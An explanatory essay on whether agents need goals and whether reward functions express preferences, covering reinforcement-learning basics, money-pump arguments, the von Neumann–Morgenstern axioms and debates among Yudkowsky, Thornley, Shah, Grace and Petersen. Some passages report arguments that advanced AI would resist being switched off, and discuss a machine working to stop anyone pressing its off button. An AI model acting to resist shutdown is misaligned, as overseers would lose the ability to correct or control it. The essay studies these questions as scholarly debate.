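# Whether Agents Need Goals, and Whether Reward Functions Are Preferences

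## Agents, goals, rewards and preferences

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings. People are agents, and most writers also count animals, robots and many computer programs. Writers often explain what an agent does by naming its goal, the state of affairs or standard that its behaviour aims at. Behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs because it tends to bring about the goal, and changes when it no longer does. For example, a thirsty man walks to the kitchen because he can get water from the tap, and he goes elsewhere if he learns the tap is broken.

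Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from the consequences of its own actions. It expresses goals as numbers. After each step the system receives a number, called its reward, and a learning method adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The reward function is the rule that determines which reward follows which experience.

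This way of describing agents raises two questions. Must anything that acts sensibly have goals? And does a reward function used to describe an agent amount to the agent's preferences or desires?

Whether agents need goals and whether reward functions are preferences are separate questions, as a sticker chart can show. A father gives his daughter a sticker whenever she has practised the piano for twenty minutes. His rule for giving out stickers is a reward function, and it expresses his own preference that she practise. Suppose that nobody can practise sensibly without some goal. Her goal could still be something other than stickers, such as playing a particular song at her grandmother's birthday. Now suppose that sensible practice needs no goal, and that she practises at five o'clock each day out of habit. The chart might still match what she would choose if someone asked her. So settling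 whether agents need goals does not settle whether a reward function describes an agent's goals or preferences.

### The loop between agent and environment

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and observes a new state. The steps need not be equally long, and an action can be anything from applying a voltage to a robot's motor to deciding to go to graduate school.

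The agent's policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It may be a simple table or the result of a long computation. The policy alone determines how the agent behaves. In the simplest learning methods, the reward affects behaviour only through the changes that learning makes to the policy.

A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of such a task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a set of possible rewards, and a function

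p(s′, r | s, a)

which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, if the present state is s and the agent takes action a. The word "Markov" (after the mathematician Andrey Markov) marks a restriction: these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a demand on how one describes the state. If something in the past makes a difference to the future, the description of the present state has to include it.

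Their example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A learning agent inside the robot makes the high-level decisions, and it distinguishes only two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Suppose, for illustration, that a search on low battery ends in a rescue with probability 0.2, and otherwise brings in two cans and leaves the battery low. Then p(high, −3 | low, search) = 0.2, since the rescuers recharge the battery, and p(low, 2 | low, search) = 0.8. The expected reward for that step is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.

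This reward expresses the preferences of the people who set it up. They want cans off the desks, and the −3 means they dislike fetching a stranded robot as much as they like having three cans collected.

The reward comes to the agent from outside. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a person's muscles and sense organs. The reward is also part of the environment, even when something inside the body computes it, because it defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. The field does not always describe rewards this way. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of current methods, gives the usual definition in which the environment supplies the rewards, but also includes a diagram in which the agent computes them internally by comparing its own state with a goal it holds. The equations are nearly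 the same either way, but choosing one description already favours one answer about whose reward it is.

### Return, value and the temporal-difference update

An agent that took whatever paid best at the next step would often do badly over a longer stretch. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

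Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Murphy notes that 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

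The discount affects which behavior a reward function favors. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot gets no better at escaping. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's wish for speed. With discounting, faster escapes have higher returns. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

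The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = the expected value of Gₜ, given that the state at time t is s

Reward and value differ in everyday cases. Haas gives the example of coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers of mind. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

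Since the return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. An agent seldom knows these values and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimates during an episode, rather than waiting until the end to see what the return was. Haas explains this with a weather forecast. On Monday the forecast for Saturday is a 90 per cent chance of rain, and on Tuesday it is 60 per cent. Monday's figure was probably too high, and one can lower it on Tuesday without waiting for Saturday.

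In symbols, after each step the agent changes its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better one that uses the reward just received. The step size α sets how much of the gap the agent closes with each update.

Suppose an animal hears a sound and gets food one step later, and then the trial ends. The food counts as a reward of 1, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and all estimates start at 0. The end of a trial always has value 0. On the first trial the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the sound rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After the third trial it is 0.875. With further trials the value approaches 1 and the error approaches 0.

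If a light now comes on one step before the sound, the reward on that step is 0 because no food follows the light directly. But the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, and the value of the light rises to about 0.39. The light gains value because the sound that follows it already has value. If instead the experimenter withholds the food after the third trial, the error is −0.875 and the value of the sound falls by half.

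The same errors can train a policy. When a chess program captures a piece and its estimated chance of winning goes up, the rise reinforces the capture, long before the game is over.

The reward of 1 for food is the modeller's assumption about what food is worth to the animal. An experimenter supplies the food, but nobody has set the animal a task. Haas points out that a researcher designs a machine's reward to communicate what the researcher wants, whereas it is unclear where an animal's rewards come from.

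### Goal, utility function, reward function, desire

Writers on agency often move between these four terms as if they were interchangeable. Chess is a convenient place to pull them apart.

A chess player's goal is to checkmate the opponent. A goal in this sense is either reached or not, or at most partly reached. On its own, it does not determine how much risk of losing is worth taking for a better chance of winning.

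A utility function represents a preference ranking by assigning a number to each outcome. A player who rates a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0 values a guaranteed draw the same as an even gamble between winning and losing. The numbers carry no information beyond the ranking of outcomes and gambles, so adding 2 to all of them changes nothing.

A reward function assigns a number to each step. For a chess program, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for the move that wins, −1 for a loss, and 0 for draws and for every position before the end. They warn against rewarding the program for capturing pieces, since it might then learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Murphy describes maximising expected reward as a case of maximising expected utility, which is right so long as utility is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole course of events, rather than the reward for a single step. Suppose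 every step in a maze before the exit has a reward of −1, so that the best policy is to leave quickly. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step in the maze has a reward of +1, and the best policy is to stay inside for ever. Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome would not change which policy is best, but adding it to the reward for every step favours whatever lasts longer.

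Sometimes a goal translates directly into a reward function. In what Murphy calls a goal-conditioned Markov decision process, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise. Even then, the goal is a condition of the world, while the reward is a number used to train or assess the agent.

A desire is different again because it is a mental state, in this case the player's wanting to win. Philosophers disagree about whether motivation, pleasure, evaluation or reward is central to that state. Whichever view is right, a programmer can write a reward function for a chess program without knowing whether the program wants anything.

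"Preference" can mean either a pattern of choice or a mental state that helps to explain choices. In the first sense, to prefer tea to coffee is just to take tea when both are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed this reading in 1938, but most economists have not followed him. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejects both readings and argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on what the agent believes.

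### Why the questions arise

Introductory courses in artificial intelligence often define an agent without mentioning goals. Schulte's slides *Intelligent Agents*, which follow a leading textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Objectives become relevant when the topic is how to act well. On the standard account, a rational agent does the right thing, as defined by the objective people give it.

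Reinforcement learning ties the two notions more closely together. Sutton and Barto say informally that the agent's goal is to maximise the total reward it receives, and they propose as a general hypothesis that this covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In their teaching slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, they are more guarded about whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal: "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". In the chapter, however, they also write that people who want an agent to do something for them must choose rewards so that in maximising them "the agent will also achieve our goals". The "also" implies that there are two sets of goals, the agent's and the designer's, and that the reward function has to serve both.

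Sutton has since made the stronger claim that nothing is intelligent without a goal. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that a system without one is merely a behaving system. He argued that without a goal, there is no better or worse thing to do. Asked what the reward function of a general learning agent would be, he answered that it is arbitrary, and gave the examples of winning for a chess player and perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. Others in the field regard the framework itself as open to question. In 2022, researchers from artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy organised a workshop called *Is the RL problem a suitable model of agency?*, whose topics included goals, reward maximisation and value.

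## The money pump: does acting sensibly require consistent preferences?

Sutton says that without a goal there is no better or worse thing to do. His remark contains a short argument that agents need goals. Acting sensibly means choosing one option over others for a reason. A reason for choosing an option is some way in which it is better, and an option can only be better by some standard. So anything that chooses sensibly has a standard it aims to meet, and such a standard is a goal.

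How much this proves depends on what counts as a standard. Consider a postal clerk whose rule is never to open other people's letters. Her standard sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, but doesn't rank states of the world. Suppose she could stop a thief from opening five letters by opening one herself. If her goal were to have as few letters opened as possible, she would open it. She refuses, and few people would call her refusal senseless. We could say her goal is to keep to the rule, but then "goal" covers whatever guides a choice, and the conclusion is only that something guides every sensible agent.

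Some rules have no apparent point. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". If an office temp fills in forms this way because her supervisor told her to, her behaviour makes sense because of the supervisor's purpose. Without a purpose somewhere, it is hard to say what would make choosing A sensible and not merely regular. So the argument has some force against pure rule-followers, but the purpose behind a rule may belong to someone other than the agent.

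In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described a less demanding standard, which he called satisficing. An agent satisfices when it decides what is good enough and takes the first option that reaches that level. Suppose a woman selling her house decides that $300,000 will do. She turns down an offer of $280,000 and then accepts one of $310,000, never learning that another buyer would have paid $340,000 two days later. She has a goal, which is to get at least $300,000, but she doesn't need to rank the offers above that or forecast later ones. An economist might still describe her as maximising, because the expected gain from waiting another week was too small to justify the wait. Simon argued that people seldom have the information or the time to make that calculation, and that they manage without it.

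Now suppose the offers of $310,000 and $340,000 arrive on the same morning. Her rule lets her take either. Taking the lower one looks foolish only if she would like the extra $30,000. If she would, her rule ignores a preference she has, and by taking the lower offer she loses something she wants. A second argument that agents must have objectives starts from losses of this kind.

### Paying to go round in a circle

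A trader owns a lamp and ten dollars. She prefers a clock to the lamp, a rug to the clock, and the lamp to the rug, and would pay a dollar for each swap. A dealer offers her a clock for the lamp and a dollar, then a rug for the clock and a dollar, and then her lamp back for the rug and a dollar. She accepts each offer and ends up with her lamp and seven dollars. She has lost three dollars, although she did what she preferred at every step, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

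No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give the clock a higher number than the lamp, the rug a higher number than the clock, and the lamp a higher number than the rug. The lamp's number would then be higher than itself, which is impossible.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a professor who three times pays a dean a $20 bribe to exchange one job contract for another, and ends up with the contract he was first offered. Gustafsson sets the story in 1955, the year Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the argument. He notes that they credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

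A trader who knows the dealer's plan in advance can avoid the money pump by reasoning backwards from the last offer. If she holds the rug, she will pay to get the lamp back, so swapping the clock for the rug would leave her with the lamp and three dollars less. She would rather keep the clock, so she pays one dollar for it, refuses the rug, and ends up with something she prefers to what she had.

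Gustafsson answers with a sequence in which the payment comes first. The dealer offers to go away and leave her with the lamp if she pays him a dollar. If she refuses, he will offer her the rug for the lamp, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the clock for the lamp, also free. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take the clock, so at the offer before it she is choosing between the rug and the clock, and she would take the rug. Her choice at the start is therefore between the lamp less a dollar and the rug. She prefers the lamp by more than a dollar, so she pays. Her foresight thus leads her to lose a dollar, when she could have kept the lamp for nothing by refusing all three offers.

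The trader might object that she wasn't choosing between the same things each time, since a lamp she paid to keep differs from a lamp she kept for free. If any such difference can count, no sequence of choices is inconsistent, and any behaviour maximises some utility function. Gustafsson blocks this objection by treating two outcomes as the same whenever a rational person would have to be indifferent between them. He uses the dealer to show that something is wrong with the trader's preferences, and doesn't suppose that such dealers are common.

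### Four axioms and a theorem

Avoiding cycles is only part of what economists usually mean by consistent preferences. The full standard comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. "Weakly prefers" means "likes at least as much". The four axioms are these:

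- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y, or Y to X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when the remaining chance goes to the same Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

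According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when Σ pₓ(o) u(o) ≥ Σ pᵧ(o) u(o)

where pₓ(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, pᵧ(o) is its probability in Y, and each sum runs over all outcomes. In other words, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

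Suppose the trader has made her preferences consistent, and now likes the clock best, then the lamp, then the rug. We can give the clock a utility of 1 and the rug a utility of 0. To find the lamp's utility, we can ask her what chance of getting the clock, and otherwise the rug, would be as good as getting the lamp for certain. If she answers 70 per cent, the lamp's utility is 0.7. She would therefore keep the lamp rather than trade it for a coin toss between the clock and the rug, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

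The trader's answers determine these numbers, so the numbers represent her own preferences. Deriving rewards for single steps from utilities for whole outcomes requires a fifth axiom.

### The argument reaches artificial intelligence

The theorem alone gives nobody a reason to obey the axioms. Money pumps are supposed to give one, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI systems in 2007. Most later writers discuss the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect an AI to use expected utility merely because textbooks do. He argues that an agent that cannot be described as using expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, meaning it could have done better by its own standards in some respect without doing worse in any other.

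One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Robert can buy a liver transplant for $1,000,000, which saves one life, or a dialysis machine for $100,000, which saves three. If he buys the liver and rejects the machine, he could have saved two more lives for a tenth of the money. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, his choices fit some constant price per life, say $500,000, except when an option costs more than he has left in his budget. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert need not have such a price in mind, and may find the idea offensive.

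A similar argument applies to probabilities. Someone who gives a coin a 0.6 probability of landing heads and a 0.7 probability of landing tails should be willing to trade an apple for 0.8 of an apple if it lands heads and 0.8 of an apple if it lands tails, because they value the offer at (0.6 + 0.7) × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. But they will receive only 0.8 of an apple whichever way the coin lands, so they are certain to lose a fifth of an apple.

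Independence is harder to defend, because ordinary people break it. Yudkowsky adapts an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the certain million is better only if u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m). The 45 per cent chance is better only if 0.45 u($5m) > 0.5 u($1m), which is the same as 0.9 u($5m) > u($1m) and so contradicts the first inequality.

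To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss that decides whether the person plays for the large sums, and a switch that selects the gamble. Before the toss, she faces a 50 per cent chance of $1 million or a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and she pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she faces a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and she pays another penny to move the switch back. She could predict that she would change her mind, so she would keep her two pennies if she looked ahead, just as the trader kept her three dollars. Gustafsson therefore builds more elaborate sequences of choices for independence too.

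Yudkowsky believes that many theorems point to the same conclusion. But he grants in a note that nothing in his essay is strictly a coherence theorem, and that his examples are intuitive reasons to think one ought to exist. Other writers used the conclusion to predict how AI will behave. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies, so it will maximise expected utility, and will therefore probably pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

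### An egg, an album and a dollar

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none supports the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Betting arguments like the one about the coin constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes preferences that are already complete and transitive.

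Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. If she is offered two pots of ten dollar bills each, she is indifferent between them, and adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes her prefer it. If she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may prefer neither, even when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

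Those who define preference as a pattern of choice may object that she has to choose something. But you can't tell from one choice whether she is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. If she trades the egg for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, she was not indifferent.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps like this are ubiquitous in ordinary life, and that orthodox decision theory classifies people who have them as irrational and offers them no other guidance.

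A dealer might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar, which she prefers to the egg alone. The dealer offers her the album for both. She has no preference between the two options, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again. If she does, she has lost a dollar for nothing, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

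Nothing forced her to, however. Thornley proposes a policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the egg plus a dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This goes against none of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every remaining option were worse than something it had given up, and an agent with foresight would have avoided that situation.

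The same policy doesn't help the trader with the lamp in this way. If the dealer asks for his dollar first, she would refuse the clock at the end because she likes it less than the rug she has just declined. She would keep her lamp and her money, but only by acting against her preference for the clock over the lamp. So money pumps give a better argument against cyclic preferences than against gaps in preferences.

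In a comment on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proved a small theorem about an agent that names a price for moving between any two possible worlds. If no sequence of moves can drain the agent of money, its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that ruling out cycles is far from enough to make the agent an expected-utility maximiser. Shah noted that his set-up assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

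### Does a consistent policy close the gap?

An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a policy that avoids missed gains as well as losses. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once described an agent that keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, and argued that there was nothing wrong with it. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents*, he withdrew this and concluded that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. An agent that never swaps without a strict preference can miss gains. Suppose it holds the egg, and it could exchange the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap, so it never gets the dollar. But the problem is its rule against swapping, which an agent with the same gap in its preferences need not follow.

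Sami Petersen gives a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent discards any available plan that is strictly worse than another. It may then pick any remaining plan that isn't worse than one that was open to it earlier. In the choice just described, it discards the plan of keeping the egg alone, because another plan leads to the egg and a dollar. It makes the first swap, and may then keep the album or take the egg with the dollar. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance decides some of what happens. The proofs don't need full transitivity, only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

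A reader commented that such an agent, once it has picked a plan, behaves exactly as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. When options appear that the agent didn't know about, the rule can settle choices that its preferences leave open, as when the owner of the album has to refuse the egg. Petersen proves that there is a limit to this. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, its choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

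Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to design a machine that won't resist being switched off. The commenter worried that the machine would pick a plan in which nobody presses the off button, and then work to stop anyone from pressing it. For someone who has to control the machine, that would be as bad as a preference for keeping the button unpressed. But the worry doesn't show that sensible agents need complete preferences, because the rule protects the agent from loss whether or not an observer could later describe its behaviour with a complete ranking.

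Gustafsson does think that rationality requires completeness. He concedes that the dealer with the egg and the album cannot count on a profit, since the owner may simply stop after one swap. So he devises a sequence of four offers, which starts with the owner holding the egg:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. If she declines, pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. If she declines again, exchange the egg for the album.
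4. If she declines once more, exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she declines all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. Suppose her gap is wide enough that a dollar or two makes no difference. She might then accept or decline the fourth offer, so if she declines the third, she risks getting the album less a dollar when she could have had the album without paying. None of the outcomes she could reach by declining is one she prefers to the album, so Gustafsson argues that a careful agent will accept the third offer. At the second offer, then, she might pay $2 for the egg or go on and take the album. If she declines the first offer, she risks paying $2 instead of $1, again with no prospect of anything she prefers, so she pays the dollar.

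Thornley's policy removes the risk. Having turned down the album at the third offer, she would never accept the album less a dollar at the fourth. She can decline everything and keep her egg. Gustafsson replies that options she has turned down, including the album, are a sunk cost, and that a rational agent considers only what it can still get.

This is the main point of disagreement, and the answer depends on what the argument is meant to show. Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, and his principle about sunk costs has some appeal there. The argument about AI is a prediction that capable systems will have complete preferences because they would otherwise lose things they want. But a system could easily prevent that loss by remembering what it has turned down, so Thornley's argument is stronger when applied to AI.

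The rest of Gustafsson's case is also weaker without completeness, because his arguments for full transitivity and for independence rely on it. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of a bad outcome and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, which may be extravagant but doesn't guarantee a loss.

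In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue against many forms of incompleteness in what is good, morally or for a person, without relying on a money pump. One of their two main principles is that a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. If they are right, there may be fewer gaps in value than people suppose, but an agent could still have gaps in its preferences.

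### What the trader already wants

Even if the money pump argument is sound, real systems may still be vulnerable to being pumped, and some successful organisations are. Suppose three directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. Ana ranks them in that order, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carla ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has the trader's cycle. Yet companies whose boards vote by majority survive in competitive markets. An exploiter would have to know about the cycle and control the choices on offer. Lying is usually easier, and it works just as well against a victim whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Making all of one's preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as spotting lies.

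According to AI Impacts, the danger of loss makes an agent more consistent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the loss is likely enough to be worth attention, and the agent wants to avoid the loss and can change its own preferences. Under these conditions, more consistency probably helps an agent pursue its goals more effectively. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans will waste much of its effort, as one expands into textiles and the next closes everything outside the main business. There is therefore some pressure towards consistency, but AI Impacts leaves open how strong it is and adds that it affects only agents that already have preferences.

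The trader's loss depends on her already wanting the goods and her dollars, if only to buy other things. Yudkowsky says in a note that his argument assumes an agent that would rather have more money than less, and he also makes clear that it does not prove that Robert must want to save lives. A money pump can show that some combinations of preferences are self-defeating, but not that an agent must have preferences at all. Shah concludes that the case for expecting goal-directed AI has to rest on other grounds.

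If the agent that always takes the option labelled "A" replaces the trader, and the dealer labels every swap "A", the agent pays a dollar for the clock, a dollar for the rug and a dollar to get the lamp back. It has followed its rule without a mistake. If it wants neither lamps nor money, it has lost nothing it cares about, and the missing three dollars matter only to whoever gave it the money.

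## The twitching robot: does every behaviour serve some goal?

An agent that always takes the option labelled "A" seems to want nothing, but we could also say that it wants to take options labelled "A" and always succeeds. If that counts as a goal, then everything that acts has one. Shah gave a short proof of this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), using a robot that constantly twitches as one of his examples.

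Suppose the robot sits on a workbench and jerks its arm to the left or to the right once a second, in an order that its program fixes. Let h be the history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and let a be the next action. Shah defines a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

After ten seconds the robot has collected 10. A robot that jerked left once when this one jerked right would have 9. No policy can collect more than 1 a second, and this robot always collects 1 a second whatever else happens, so it maximises expected utility.

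The proof needs a small change if the robot can break. Suppose the third jerk tips it off the bench and smashes it, so it ends with 3 points. A robot that jerked the other way on the third step would miss one point but stay on the bench and keep collecting more, so U would rank it above the robot that fell. We can fix this by giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy. The robot that stays on the bench then ends with 2 points, fewer than the 3 earned by the robot that falls.

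U has the form of a reward function, since it assigns a number to each step, but it expresses nobody's preferences. The robot's builder may not have cared about the order of the jerks, and nothing inside the robot has to correspond to U. An observer derived the numbers from the robot's behaviour.

The trick works because U ranks whole histories. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted the days in between. If U could rank only snapshots of the world at a single moment, fewer behaviours would count as consistent. But Shah points out that snapshots leave out some of what we care about, and that nobody has shown an AI system would have a utility function over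 them.

Shah argues that every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so we cannot infer that a system has a goal just because its behaviour fits a utility function. He admits that he relies on an intuitive idea of goal-directedness, but few people would say that the twitching robot has a goal, or that an agent does if its action for every possible history was chosen at random.

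One could object that a twitching robot is stupid, and that an intelligent agent would have goals. Shah replies that a machine could have an accurate model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, and still twitch because the model doesn't affect its motors. Sutton would presumably refuse to call this machine intelligent, since he regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, but that makes the link between intelligence and goals true by definition. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theorems about consistent preferences.

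Shah was criticising the argument that a powerful AI maximising a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and the mistake is assigning 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This mistake would not cause a catastrophe. The danger comes from slightly wrong goals, and a machine can maximise a function like this one without having a goal.

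### Preferences on the inside

Grace accepts that the proof is valid but thinks people infer too much from it. She calls the twitching creature Alex and supposes that it has real preferences and beliefs, which produce its behaviour. An observer can still write down a utility function that Alex's twitches maximise. But if Alex's own preferences don't favour those twitches, and Alex can notice this and correct itself, its behaviour will change.

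Grace describes two couples in parked cars to show that inner preferences can differ while behaviour stays the same. The first couple is enjoying sitting there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than she first had for $5. Perhaps the assistant wanted this sequence of purchases, or likes saying yes to offers. But if it wants her to have a good membership and keep her money, and weighs these inconsistently across offers, it has a reason to change.

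Grace guesses that becoming consistent will usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose a creature will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it becomes consistent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It will want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a learning method that grades a system by its results will remove preferences for running in circles, even though those preferences fit some utility function over histories.

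The pressure can't be overwhelming, since people still make Allais's inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, as Grace notes. If Alex has only a tendency to twitch and no preferences, any pressure to change might have to come from its makers. Shah replies that the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this already assumes goal-directedness. Grace is right, though, that the robot's preferences, if it has any, depend on what happens inside it, not on whether an observer can construct U.

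### A bad theory of the robot

Ronny Fernandez also accepts Shah's proof, but thinks it misses a connection between utility and goals. He points out that U is useless for predicting the robot, because we can't tell which jerk earns the next point until we know which jerk comes next. U explains the robot's jerks no better than calling the woman down the street a witch explains every mishap in the village.

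Fernandez imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the robot. One program simply prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that U ranks highest, but it is longer and predicts no better. By contrast, we'd do much better to predict a chess program's next move by asking what we would play in its position if we wanted to win, even though we could in principle calculate the move by hand from its code. On Fernandez's account, a system seems goal-directed to us when we can best predict it by modelling it as maximising expected utility.

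The best way to predict a system depends on who is predicting. Shah objected that many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal. He had already suggested in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that we may talk of goals when we don't understand how something works. For example, people once explained the complexity of living things by an intelligent designer. Natural selection replaced that explanation and allowed far more detailed predictions, such as how long evolutionary changes take. If we attribute goals to machines only because we lack a better explanation, those goals reflect our ignorance and tell us little about the machines.

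An example in the same essay supports a less sceptical view. Two programs play noughts and crosses perfectly. The first uses the rules to search for the best move, while the second looks up its move in a huge table. They play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second now loses to any attentive opponent. Thinking of the first program as trying to win lets us predict what it will do in a new situation, so the goal is more than a summary of its past moves.

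The robot can't pass a test like this. Goal-directed behaviour changes when it no longer brings about the goal, but U assigns points to the jerks themselves. The prescribed jerk earns its point in every situation, so the robot has nothing to adapt to.

### Agents and devices

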